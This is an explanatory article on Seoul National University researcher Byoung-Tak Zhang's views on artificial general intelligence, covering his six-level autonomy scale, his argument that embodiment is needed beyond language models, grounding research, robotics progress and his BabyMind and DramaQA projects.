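# Byoung-Tak Zhang on artificial general intelligence: prospects, timing and the path to it

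## Who Byoung-Tak Zhang is and what they mean by AGI

Byoung-Tak Zhang (장병탁) is a computer scientist at Seoul National University who works on machine learning, brain-inspired computing and robots. English-language news outlets in Korea also spell the name Jang Byung-tak or Jang Byeong-tak. Zhang's stated goal is human-level AI, a machine that perceives, plans, acts and learns in the real world as a person does. Zhang puts this on the same level as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and do the full range of tasks a human mind can. Zhang thinks large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will not achieve this alone. In Zhang's view, a machine also needs a body to learn about the world and must set and revise its own goals.

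진 (2026) reports in *한국형 제조특화 로봇이 美·中 패권 뚫을 무기...피지컬 GPT 선도해야*, an interview for ZDNet Korea, that Zhang came across a paper on artificial neural networks as a third-year undergraduate in the 1980s and became absorbed in the idea of robots that think and act like people. Neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain's nerve cells, were then outside the academic mainstream. Zhang went to Germany to study them, took a doctorate at Bonn in 1992 and has taught in Seoul since 1997. The SNU Biointelligence Lab, Zhang's research group at Seoul National University, lists a professorship in computer science and adjunct posts in cognitive science and brain science. Zhang also led the university's AI institute from its opening in 2019. By then, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks to find patterns in data themselves, had become the dominant approach in AI. Zhang told 진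 that AI advanced far more in the past ten years than in the sixty before them.

Zhang is also the founder and head of Tomorrow Robotics (투모로로보틱스), which develops AI models for controlling robots. This commercial interest matters when Zhang argues that the next stage of AI depends on robots, and most of all when Zhang asks for government support. In the June 2026 interview, Zhang called for more state money for physical AI, the industry's term for AI that senses and acts in the physical world, as robots and self-driving cars do. Three months later, according to 박 (2026), in *장병탁 교수 "피지컬 AI는 이제 시작…데이터 팩토리 더 투자해야*, Zhang argued that Korea had fallen thirty years behind in language models but could still compete in physical AI, which was only starting, and should therefore invest more in "data factories", which collect data from industrial sites. A company that trains robot models stands to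 gain from both kinds of spending.

In 2015, Zhang gave a conference talk titled "Learning through experimentation: The missing ingredient for human-level artificial intelligence". The company's robot models were due for commercial release only in 2026, so the interest does not explain where the views came from.

That talk is listed in SNU Biointelligence Lab's *Talks and Tutorials Offered by Byoung-Tak Zhang*, which has more than fifty international entries from 1997 onward, with titles and dates but no texts. The titles show that Zhang kept returning to machines that act on their own account, as in "Ontogenesis of Agency in Machines" (2014) and "Self-reflective Learning" (2019). The domestic talks on the lab's home page include "Robots with Free Will", for an audience of philosophers and cognitive scientists in 2017. Zhang has also written a 2017 book on deep learning and, with colleagues,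 many research papers on particular learning methods and robot systems. For Zhang's broader views on AGI, the main sources are lecture slides, press interviews, and articles in the magazine of the Korean Institute of Information Scientists and Engineers, the country's computing society. Zhang's later slides cite one of those articles, *인간지능과 기계지능* ("Human Intelligence and Machine Intelligence", 2018), for "cognitive AI", Zhang's name for a third generation of AI after rule-based systems and neural networks. The slides contain definitions and diagrams without the spoken argument that connected them, and in the interviews Zhang gives reasons in a sentence or two at a time, for general readers, so readers often have to piece together why Zhang holds a view.

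### The six-level scale

Zhang's clearest account of what would count as AGI is in *The Brain That Wouldn’t Die* (Zhang, 2021), a set of slides for an online symposium on brain engineering on 25 February 2021. The slides start from a description of human intelligence. People solve problems by taking one action after another in an uncertain world, in pursuit of a long-term goal, which is more than "a single perception-to-action mapping", that is, one input and one response. Human-level AI therefore needs a goal-directed, autonomous ability to keep perceiving, planning, acting and learning. The loop in which an agent senses, acts, senses the result and learns from it is called the perception–action cycle, and it is central to much of Zhang's work. Another slide places human-level AI where mind (software and data) meets body (hardware). AI that learns and acts through a physical body in this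 way is called embodied AI.

Three slides later, Zhang presents a scale of six levels, which they credit to their own lecture from the month before, "The Future of Artificial Intelligence: Superintelligence". In *Professor Jang Byung-tak of Seoul National University Department of Computer Science Lecture*, Park announced a talk with the same title at a public library in Seoul that June, so Zhang probably showed the scale, or something close to it, to lay audiences as well.

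| Level | Zhang's name | What the system does for itself | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human programming | Nothing: people write the program | Tool |
| 2 | Automatic programming | Writes its own algorithms | Oracle |
| 3 | Self-teaching | Generates its own training data | Genie |
| 4 | Self-reflection | Revises its own objective function | Sovereign |
| 5 | Human-level learning | Adjusts its own purposes and mission | AGI, or human-level AI |
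| 6 | Superhuman learning | Surpasses humans at what level 5 does | Superintelligence |

Level 1 has only a name and a label on the slides, but they clearly imply that a person decides every step and the machine carries it out.

At level 2 the AI writes the algorithm. Zhang's example is neural architecture search, in which software tries out many designs for a neural network and keeps the ones that perform best, a job that engineers used to do by hand. Zhang was already familiar with the idea, having given tutorials in 1997 and 1998 on genetic programming, a technique that evolves computer programs by variation and selection. Zhang also labels this level "oracle" and claims that such a system answers any question. It is unclear why a machine that designs its own networks should be able to do that, and an oracle could just as well run on an algorithm that people wrote. Zhang seems to have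 paired two separate lists, with names that describe how a machine learns and labels that describe what it does for its user.

At level 3, self-teaching, the machine generates its own training data. Zhang's main example is self-supervised learning, where the system hides part of its data from itself and learns to predict the missing part from the rest, without human labels. "Generates" somewhat overstates this, since people still collected the data from which the machine makes its exercises. Zhang adds continual learning, the ability to keep learning new things over time. The genie at this level carries out any command.

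At level 4, a self-reflective system changes its own objective function, the numerical score that training pushes it to improve. People choose that score at the lower levels. Zhang ties this change to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and uses the improvement to improve itself further, and writes "Seed AI" on the slide in quotation marks. The placement is striking because if a system below human level can already improve itself in this way, levels 5 and 6 might follow with little further help from people.

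At level 5, which Zhang calls both "human-level AI" and "AGI", the AI adjusts its own purposes and mission. This goes beyond level 4, which concerns the score used to steer training, because a purpose is what that score serves. At level 6, superintelligence, the AI does the same thing better than humans do. Zhang illustrates these top two levels with household robots, whereas many writers on superintelligence imagine a mind in a data centre. The picture for AGI shows a home robot from Seoul National University, and the one for superintelligence comes from the 2012 film *Robot & Frank*, about an old man and the robot that looks after the house.

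The labels for the first four levels go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished tools, which would work like ordinary software and pursue no goals of their own; oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next; and sovereigns, which act in the world on an open-ended mandate. Zhang's slides don't credit Bostrom for the labels, but they explain them in almost the same way. Bostrom was comparing ways to build a machine already far beyond human ability and considering which would be safest, whereas Zhang turned the four alternatives into successive levels, all below human ability.

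The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who used it in a 2001 paper for a system that starts small and grows into a general intelligence by rewriting itself. Zhang knew Yudkowsky's work, because Zhang credits Yudkowsky and the futurist David Wood for the chart that closes the slides. Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's paper are also cited in a Korean magazine article, *인공지능과 스마트머신* ("Artificial Intelligence and Smart Machines", 2017). Zhang is a likely author, since Zhang wrote or co-wrote seven of its sixteen references, but no author is listed in its catalogue entry, so the article is weak evidence of when Zhang took up either idea.

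### Autonomy or performance

From bottom to top, the scale lists what people normally supply to a learning machine: the algorithm, the data, the score and the purpose. At each step up to AGI, the machine takes over one more of these. The closing chart shows the same progression, from systems that follow given goals and methods, to systems that work out their own methods, to systems that work out their own goals. The steps up to AGI depend on how much the system decides for itself, and only the last step, from AGI to superintelligence, depends on how well it performs.

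Unlike Zhang's, most definitions of AGI set the bar by performance. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an overview for IBM, find no consensus among experts, but their own definition is typical: a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which mentions autonomy but still sets the bar by performance. Some definitions are closer to Zhang's because they put learning first. The AI researcher Pei Wang, whom Bergmann and Downie also cite, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, though this does not require the system to choose its own goals.

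Two people could agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. For example, a system might draft better contracts than the best lawyers, design better bridges than the best engineers, outdo the experts at every other desk job, and learn a new profession in an afternoon, yet never set a goal of its own. It would wait for an instruction, carry it out and stop. This system would more than meet the usual definition of AGI, which is based on cognitive tasks. Whether it would meet OpenAI's definition is debatable, because it might run a year-long project without supervision but never choose one, and people could disagree about whether that is "highly autonomous". On Zhang's scale the system is a genie. It may write its own algorithms and generate its own data, but as long as its objectives come from outside, it stays at level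 3, two levels short of AGI.

A serious objection to Zhang's test comes from Bostrom's original scheme. In that scheme, a genie can be as intelligent as a sovereign, and the two differ in what their makers have built them to do with their intelligence. The step from level 3 to level 4 may therefore measure permission more than ability. A company that deliberately kept its system obedient would keep it at a lower level without making it any less capable.

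Zhang's best available answer is that autonomy is part of competence when a machine has to work in an open world. ETNews reported that Zhang said at the AI institute's first anniversary that it was time for AI to leave a closed world and enter an open one. In a closed world such as the game of Go, people can fix the rules and the score in advance. A household or a factory floor keeps changing, and nobody can write down beforehand everything that will need doing or how to score it. A machine that cannot revise its own objectives will sooner or later get stuck there.

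This answer works for the smaller goals that arise during a long task, but it does not obviously extend to purposes. Many people spend their working lives on ends that an employer chose and are still considered generally intelligent, though they can resign. Zhang's description of human-level AI is also less demanding than level 5. It requires autonomy in pursuing a long-term goal but doesn't specify who chooses the goal. If the obedient system had a robot body and kept learning from its actions, it could meet that description while still ranking as a genie on the scale.

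Having a body is a separate requirement, and the one Zhang stresses in interviews. In *Humans and AI Will Live and Evolve Together*, an undated Seoul National University interview from after the release of ChatGPT, Zhang described the aim of their research as "Human-level, rather than machine-level, or virtual-world AI!" and then discussed robots that learn through their own sensors. The interview gives brewing coffee and cleaning a room as examples of what AI could not yet do. Both tasks test performance in the physical world, and a machine could complete them without choosing its own purpose.

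## Why Zhang thinks language models fall short

Most of Zhang's case against relying on language models alone comes from two interviews: the undated one with Seoul National University and the June 2026 one with 진. Zhang doesn't set out a formal argument in either, but together their remarks amount to this:

1. Language models learn from text and some images.
2. Understanding a thing also takes seeing it, hearing it, touching it and using it.
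3. A model trained on text therefore handles words without fully understanding them.
4. Human-level AI therefore needs a body.

Zhang told 진 that deep learning had changed everything, because engineers no longer had to write human knowledge into machines as rules. In the university interview, Zhang also credited ChatGPT with reading texts, composing new ones and succeeding with the public where earlier chatbots had failed. But Zhang thought it lacked a grasp of context, saying that it "appears to understand everything" but was "on the level of playing with words".

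Zhang said AI could not tell at a glance whether Zhang and the interviewer were having an interview, a seminar or a discussion. It would have to know cups and buckets by sight as well as by name to tell them apart, and it would need many kinds of experience, including sound, to understand them properly. Zhang called this "currently impossible" and concluded that AI needs a physical body. The interviewer contrasted the coffee and cleaning examples with Korea's university entrance exam, whose problems AI could already solve. The conversation example tests perception, the cup example tests understanding of meaning and the coffee example tests skilled action, so a machine could pass one and fail the others.

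### What the models take in

Zhang told 진 that generative AI had so far learned mostly from text and at most from still images. That was already out of date in June 2026. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, a University of Southern California article from April 2026, says ChatGPT and Gemini analyse video as well as images and text. A model that can describe a filmed scene can probably tell an interview from a seminar about as well as a person shown the same clip, so that example is also out of date.

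McNulty writes about a paper in the journal *Neuron* by the neuroscientist Akila Kadambi and colleagues, who agree with Zhang. In one of their examples, a cluster of moving dots traces a person's walk. People easily see the walker, but AI systems have mistaken the dots for constellations. Kadambi says this is because AI "does not experience the real world". The lack of a body may be the cause, but the failure could also come from too little training on motion, which more video might fix.

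Zhang's argument is stronger for the other senses. They told 진 that most of what people take in through the five senses has not yet become data, so today's AI in effect ignores it. In *진하영 이사 "피지컬AI, GPT-2~3 단계⋯남은 과제는 '손기술'"*, 최 (2026) reports a similar point about movement from an executive at the robotics company RLWRLD, who said that data on how human hands and joints move is hardly available online, so companies have to collect it on site. RLWRLD and Zhang's company both have an interest in this claim, since they sell models trained on such data. The point is still hard to dispute, because the internet has plenty of video of people picking up cups but almost no record of how hard they squeezed.

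### How much meaning text can carry

Grounding is the connection between a word and the things, sensations and actions it refers to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the grounding problem in 1990 with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who goes from one unknown word to the next and never reaches a meaning. Zhang takes a similar view of ChatGPT. In *Language writ large*, a later essay on ChatGPT, Harnad agrees that language models completely lack grounding in the senses and in movement, but suggests that constraints inherent in language at a very large scale may account for some of the models' apparent depth.

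*Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats the role of grounding in human meaning as an open question and asks whether models do worse on concepts where grounding ought to matter. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated. People were asked, for example, how arousing the word "flower" is and how much they experience a flower by smell or through actions of the torso. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini and checked whether a model agreed with a person as closely as one person agrees with another.

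| Kind of question | Comparisons (dimensions × models) | Model showed no shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses or movement | 28 (7 × 4) | 16 |
| The senses | 24 (6 × 4) | 4 |
| Movement | 20 (5 × 4) | 2 |

Zhang would expect roughly this pattern, in which the models differ most from people on questions about using the body. All six successes in the bottom two rows came from GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. But these models are old; GPT-4 came out in 2023.

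Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind, as psychologists had earlier asked people. They sorted the answers into four types (the senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and word association) and compared each noun's mix of types with the mix in people's answers. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the estimated correlation between groups of people was 0.97. In a second experiment with other words, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models relied too much on word association and mentioned emotions and inner states too rarely, and larger models did not reliably do better.

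The same models did far better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly to rate 751 nouns on dimensions such as colour, touch and emotion. The best model reached 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and on this test larger models did do better. So text does seem to give models much of the relevant knowledge, but when they answer freely they don't use it as people do. The free-answer test also measures resemblance to people, which is not quite the same as understanding. Someone who hears "justice" and thinks of courts before anger does not obviously understand justice any less.

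Language models can close some of the gap without a body. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) attributes the gap to the absence of direct interaction with the physical world, as Zhang does, but the remedy it studies is more training. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, training a model on a portion of the human ratings can substantially improve the ratings it produces. Zhang could fairly reply that people with bodies produced those human ratings, so the model is relying on their experience. But people also rely on the experience of others. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision represent colour concepts much as sighted people do, and Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu's study, note that people can acquire new concepts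 from language alone as well as from the senses.

Training on images does not reliably solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training came closer to people on visual questions. But in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), models trained on images did no better than their text-only counterparts at telling sensory contrasts apart. Most models scored between 50% and 70%, and BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest at 72.21%. This result casts doubt on the expectation that visual training will ground a model's words, and on Zhang's idea that text is what holds the models back. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) adds a caution about poor scores, since weak sensory representations in today's models do not rule out better ones later.

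The evidence supports a modest version of Zhang's claim. Models trained on text capture a good deal about how things look and feel to people, but they capture movement least well, and they do not use this information quite as people do. "Without fully understanding" describes this fairly, but "playing with words" is too strong.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics makes "playing with words" look stronger still. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (November 2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Alpöge had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified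 it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. Less than two weeks later Anthropic posted a solution to another famous question, the invariant subspace problem, and this time an internal model found the argument, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

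Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a system that only strung together plausible mathematical phrases would fail at the first gap. One could still argue that a system can produce a correct proof without understanding it, but that argument requires a test of understanding other than performance, and all of Zhang's examples test performance.

The proofs are much weaker evidence that Claude understands cups. Zhang's argument concerns things that people see and handle, and prime numbers are not among them. The cognitive scientists George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez did argue in a 2000 book that arithmetic grows out of bodily experiences such as collecting objects and moving along a path. If they are right, Claude, which has no body, must have picked up the results of that experience from what mathematicians wrote. So the proofs refute the claim that there is no deep understanding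 without a body, but a machine without one may still understand the physical world poorly.

### Coffee and cleaning

The contrast between passing an entrance exam and making coffee is an example of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to get computers to reason like adults than to perceive and move like a one-year-old. Since the interview, language models have become even better at exams, and robots have begun to improve at physical tasks such as making coffee.

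In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running one of its models had done some tidying in kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though with mistakes. Later that year it reported that a robot running a newer model could make espresso for hours at a machine it had practised on.

Progress in 2026 is easiest to see in warehouses. 홍 (2026), in *이시행 연구원 "피지컬 AI가 풀어야 할 가장 어려운 과제"*, reports a ten-hour parcel-sorting contest in May 2026 between a person and a robot from the company Figure. The person sorted 12,924 parcels, at 2.79 seconds each, and the robot sorted 12,732, at 2.83 seconds each. Early in 2025 the robot had needed about five seconds. In October 2026, according to 이데일리's *투모로로보틱스, 로봇 AI ‘하빌리스 브레인 0’ 공개* (2026), Zhang's own company announced a model for picking up and moving objects that succeeded in 99.55% of simulated tasks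 and completed 400 real warehouse picks in a row. But a robot that fails about once in every 130 picks could still complete 400 in a row, and at that failure rate it would break a lot of cups in a year of housework.

Homes are harder for robots than warehouses because every kitchen is different and much of the work needs a delicate touch. LG showed a home robot, CLOiD, doing chores in early 2026. Yet in October a robotics lead at LG's own AI research institute told the audience, according to 홍, that robots were still clumsy, slower than people and weak in places they had not seen before. Nvidia's robotics chief, Deepu Talla, was similarly cautious in November. In 권 (2026), *엔비디아 부사장 "자율주행·이동로봇, 초기 상용화 진입…휴머노이드는 아직"*, Talla said that very precise handling with five fingers still needed considerable research because robots' "brains" were not yet up to it. Both firms have a commercial reason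 to sound optimistic, so their caution carries some weight. A robot that could walk into a stranger's home, find the coffee and clean up afterwards, day after day, still seems out of reach, so Zhang's example mostly stands.

The coffee test is weaker as evidence about understanding. A person paralysed from the neck down cannot brew coffee either, but may still know exactly how to do it. The test shows that a machine needs a body to do physical work, which nobody denies, but not that it needs one to learn what coffee, cups and kitchens are.

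### A body or better data

Zhang's last step, from "many kinds of experience" to "a physical body", overlooks the possibility of getting sight and sound from cameras and microphones fixed to a wall. Zhang told 진 that temperature, humidity and camera readings from a factory also count as physical data, although a factory sensor has no body in any useful sense. According to 박, Zhang said in September 2026 that the bottleneck in physical AI was "good action data" rather than models. If so, the data is what matters, and the learner's own body is one way of getting it.

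Robots can also learn by watching people. Companies often train robots by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control to record demonstrations. This is slow and expensive. The start-up Perceptron claims to have cut its need for such recordings more than 210-fold by training on a million hours of ordinary video, according to 마 (2026), in *메타 AI 연구소 출신이 설립한 '퍼셉트론', 뭘 만드나?* If that is right, some demonstrations are still necessary, but most of the learning would come from watching others. RLWRLD says its model works in several different robot bodies, which would mean that what the model has learned is not tied to the body it learned in.

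Theories of grounding do not prove Zhang right. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* points out that grounded cognition, the research programme closest to Zhang's view, allows concepts to be grounded in features of the situation and regularities in the environment, such as the pull of gravity, as well as in the body. Kadambi and colleagues do want AI to have something like a body, but in McNulty's account they say it need not copy human biology. They would accept a better simulation of what internal bodily states do for human reasoning.

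The best argument for giving an agent its own body is that it can then try things. A video shows what happened when someone gripped a cup, but not what would have happened if they had gripped it harder. A robot can find out, and it can practise what it gets wrong. An agent can do the same more cheaply in a simulator, but only as far as the simulator's physics is accurate. The head of Doosan Robotics, who spoke after Zhang in September, listed the gap between simulation and reality among the company's main obstacles.

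Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, shares Zhang's doubts about text but proposes a different remedy. In an October 2025 speech in Seoul, covered in Asia Business Daily's *Professor Yann LeCun*, he said that learning from text alone could not produce human-level AI and that a machine had to understand the world through its senses, as a baby does. He proposes a world model, a system that predicts the next state of its surroundings from the present one. Since nobody can predict every pixel of a video, the model converts its input into a more abstract description and predicts how that will change. To act, it would predict the results of several sequences of actions and choose one that meets its goals. A machine could learn much of this by observation. Unlike Zhang, LeCun dislikes the term AGI, because he considers human intelligence itself specialised.

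Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, are closer to Zhang. They note that LeCun's papers hardly mention embodiment, and they argue that AGI cannot emerge without it. One reason they give is that language leaves out most of what it describes. For example, a person explaining whether a banana is ripe enough to eat must eventually appeal to someone's experience of eating bananas of that shade. Another is that even abstract planning depends on physical limits, such as whether a floor will bear a robot's weight. These are good reasons to think that AGI needs knowledge that comes from bodies, but not that it needs a body of its own, since people who have eaten bananas can write down what they learned.

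Tan and Jaiswal also argue that researchers disagree about what counts as AGI, and that most would be convinced only by a robot coping with the real world for a long time. That claim is about what would persuade people, and a system could have the ability before anyone put it in a robot. Unlike Zhang, who wants a physical body in the real world, they count a virtual body in a virtual environment as embodiment. They also say outright that AI can match people at many intellectual tasks without a body, which fits the proofs of 2026 better than Zhang's remarks about ChatGPT do.

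If a model trained only on video and simulation worked well in an unfamiliar kitchen the first time someone installed it in a robot, Zhang would be wrong that it had to learn about the world through a physical body of its own. He would still be right that it needed a robot to make the coffee. The result would largely fit LeCun's position, and Tan and Jaiswal could credit the virtual body the model had practised with.

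## What Zhang wants AI to take from brain and cognitive science

Zhang proposes cognitive AI, a machine that builds up knowledge by acting in the world and observing what happens. Zhang set this out in 2018 in *인간지능과 기계지능*, which cites a lot of psychology. It lists Jean Piaget's work on how children come to understand reality and *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that creatures know the world by acting in it. The references also include a 2005 essay in which Zhang was already looking for a theory of artificial minds that went beyond symbols and neural networks, so the idea predates the deep-learning boom.

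### Three generations of AI

For the 2021 symposium, Zhang condensed the article into one slide with three columns of keywords. In plainer words, they come to roughly this:

| | Symbolic AI | Connectionist AI | Cognitive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Rules that people write | Data that people collect | Feedback on the machine's own actions |
| Way of learning | Little; it deduces from the rules | Finds statistical patterns | Builds and revises knowledge over time |
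| Relation to the world | Describes it in statements | Perceives it | Acts in it |
| Typical system | Rule-based reasoner | Neural network | Agent or robot |
| Kind of thinking | System 2 | System 1 | "System 3" |

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the terms System 1, for fast intuitive judgement, and System 2, for slow deliberate reasoning. Zhang adds System 3, described on the slide only as "New". It presumably covers thinking that takes place in the body and its surroundings as well as in the head.

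The generations only roughly match the history of AI. On the next slide Zhang numbers them again, this time as supervised learning (1980–2000), unsupervised learning (2000–2020) and autonomous learning, and neural networks appear in both of the first two. The line between the second and third generations is also blurry. Zhang's slides use AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, to illustrate deep neural networks. But AlphaGo got much of its strength from playing against itself and adjusting its play according to the results, which is third-generation learning by Zhang's own keywords. It did not learn in an open world, though, because the rules of Go never change. Cognitive AI therefore seems to be less a new technique than a call for machines to use feedback outside the closed settings where it already works.

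### Fetching a banana

Zhang's diagram of the perception–action cycle connects a brain, a body and a world with arrows, but gives no worked example. In a robot fetching a banana from a table, the cycle might start with the camera picking out a yellow, curved shape behind a mug. The robot plans a path for its arm and starts to move. Halfway there, a camera on its wrist shows that the mug is in the way, so the robot pushes the mug aside and looks again. It closes its gripper on the banana, which slips. Sensors in the fingers register the slip, and the robot tightens its grip, lifts the banana and carries it over. Afterwards it adjusts its own network so that next time it moves the mug first and grips a little harder from the start.

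A symbolic program could do this only if someone had written a rule for mugs that are in the way. An image classifier, a typical second-generation system, would label the banana correctly but could not pick it up.

The cycle also makes learning harder because the robot's examples are not independent of one another, a problem Zhang's slides mention only as "Non i.i.d." Most training methods assume independence, as if the examples were photographs drawn at random from a pile, but the robot's next view of the table depends on what it has just done. If it nudges the banana towards the edge, it faces a situation that may never have come up in its training. It is likely to handle that situation worse, which takes it even further from what it knows. These small errors add up, and a robot that performs well once can fail badly when it repeats a task for an hour.

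### Principles from the brain

Zhang's slide on human-level AI describes continual perceiving, planning, acting and learning as "exactly what the brain does best". In January 2012, Zhang and colleagues published a three-part series on what engineers should copy from the brain. The first part deals with perception through several senses, *Cognitive Computing II* (2012) with learning from vision and language, and *Cognitive Computing III* (2012) with prediction and decisions in real time. The underlying question appears in a course description, SNU Biointelligence Lab's *132.650 Cognitive Neural Computation (Spring 2013)*: how does the brain act so quickly and reliably when its surroundings keep changing?

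Zhang's slides draw fifteen principles from the series, five each on the brain's structure (what it is built from), its organisation (how it stores and develops information) and its function (how it computes and behaves).

The brain's structure is sparse, in that only a small share of its cells respond to any one thing. A sparse machine would switch on only a small part of its network for each input. That would save energy and make new learning less likely to disturb what the rest of the network has learned.

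One feature of the brain's organisation is that it learns incrementally. An ordinary neural network that trains on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned for the old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In a 2017 paper on this problem, Sang-Woo Lee, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on one task and then another, and merged the two sets of connection strengths into a single network that could still do both.

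Under function, Zhang says that the brain anticipates, and he lists an internal model, goals and even desires. A machine with an internal model would predict that the banana was about to slip. LeCun's world model is based on the same idea.

These aims are sensible, but the list is too broad to guide an engineer. It includes layers, convolution and distributed processing, which deep learning already had, alongside chemical switches, which hardly anyone building AI has tried to copy. It doesn't rank the items or indicate what would go wrong without any particular one. Engineers can also arrive at brain-like features, such as sparseness, for reasons unrelated to the brain. Many large language models now activate only a fraction of their network for each word, mainly because this makes them cheaper to run.

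### Learning like a baby

BabyMind, which Zhang led, was the most direct attempt to put these ideas into practice. SNU Biointelligence Lab's *BabyMind* describes the aim as AI that learns as infants do, by interacting with the real world, from sparse, noisy, unlabelled experience. Zhang told ETNews in 2020 that the project was modelled on a child's first 24 months, and that engineers would need help from medicine, biology, psychology and even music. Four teams worked on memory and knowledge, on vision and sound, on language and emotion, and on robot behaviour.

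Two of the project's themes show what copying an infant would involve. One is curiosity, which means the machine seeks out experiences it predicts it can learn from instead of waiting for people to supply them. The other is a pair of memories, a fast one that records single events and a slow one that gradually turns them into general knowledge. In the banana example, the fast memory would record the one time the banana slipped, and the slow memory would come to hold general knowledge of how bananas behave.

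The project also built a virtual world. *VECA* (2021) describes a toolkit with a humanoid agent and 24 tasks modelled on early development, from controlling single joints to understanding what objects are for. Building such a world is in some tension with Zhang's later contrast between human-level AI and "virtual-world AI". According to AIIS, the university's AI institute, BabyMind aimed to make its program work in "a reality-based virtual environment".

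The lab's selected publications from 2019 and 2020 include work close to the theme, such as a method for continuous learning from partly labelled data, as well as papers on cutting portraits out of photographs, synthesising Korean singing and watermarking audio files. These are separate pieces of machine learning work, and the project page lists no single system that combined them and learned as a baby does.

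The closest thing to a test of the idea is a 2024 study by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University. They trained a neural network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore between the ages of six months and two years. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a machine can learn some word meanings from a small sample of one child's experience, which is encouraging for BabyMind. But the network was fairly ordinary and learned passively from recordings, with no body and no control over what it saw or heard. The result therefore supports Zhang's interest in children's data more than the claim that a machine must act to learn.

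### Understanding a television drama

In the same 2020 interview, Zhang said the AI institute wanted to imitate a child's cognitive development so that AI could "understand TV dramas and react like humans". This was the purpose of the Video Turing Test project. Dramas are a reasonable choice because following one takes vision, language, memory of earlier scenes and some idea of why people do things.

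*DramaQA* (Choi, On and colleagues, 2020), which Zhang co-authored, presents 17,983 multiple-choice questions about clips from the Korean series *Another Miss Oh*. The questions fall into four levels based on Piaget's stages of child development. Level 1 questions require one fact from a single camera shot, such as what a person is holding, and level 2 questions require several facts from a shot. Level 3 questions require facts from different moments in a longer scene, and level 4 questions mostly ask why something happened.

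Their model answered 71.14% of the five-choice questions correctly. It scored 75.96% at level 1, 74.65% at level 2, 57.36% at level 3 and 56.63% at level 4. Choi and colleagues took the decline as a sign that they had designed the levels properly. But nearly all of the decline comes between levels 2 and 3, where the average clip length rises from 3.7 to 91.3 seconds. Longer clips are harder for almost any system, so the scores are weak evidence about whether questions were hard for the model for the same reasons they would be for a child.

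The model also had help from human annotators, who had marked the main characters in the pictures and labelled their names, behaviour and emotions. When Choi and colleagues removed these labels from a version that used only pictures, its score fell from 69.22% to 59.06%.

In *Toward a Human-Level Video Understanding Intelligence*, Heo, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2021) then put AI among human players in a video version of the Turing test. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine should try to pass for a person in a written conversation. In the video version, everybody watches a clip, each player submits an answer to a question about it, and a jury tries to spot the machine from the answers. The test used 30 questions about the same drama, in five rounds of six. The human players were one adult and children aged four, ten and fourteen, and sixteen jurors voted after each round.

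The jurors picked out the AI 48.6% of the time on average, against 20% for guessing among five players. Most were right in the first two rounds, and a narrow majority were right in the fourth. In the third and fifth rounds, 62.5% and 87.5% voted for the same human instead. This result is weaker for the AI than it sounds. A four-year-old was also playing, so a wrong or odd answer did not give the AI away, and the child struggled with the format, which required full sentences or a choice among five options. The "AI" was two programs, one for each type of question. Heo and colleagues acknowledged that they had set no criterion for passing.

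Their more useful finding is that the AI's performance was much more uneven than the four-year-old's. Its scores on different parts of a story, such as objects, conversations and motives, had a standard deviation of 23.13 points, against 13.78 for the child. Children's scores on these parts rose fairly evenly with age.

### The robot models

Zhang's company, Tomorrow Robotics (its own English spelling is Tommoro Robotics), has moved from work on dramas to work on warehouses. It grew out of his lab and builds robot foundation models. In *RFM*, an article for LG's AI research institute, Lee (2026) defines such a model as universal robotic intelligence that works across various robots and tasks. The company is aiming for that breadth, and in September 2026 진 reported its plan for one model that would run on humanoid robots of different makes and builds.

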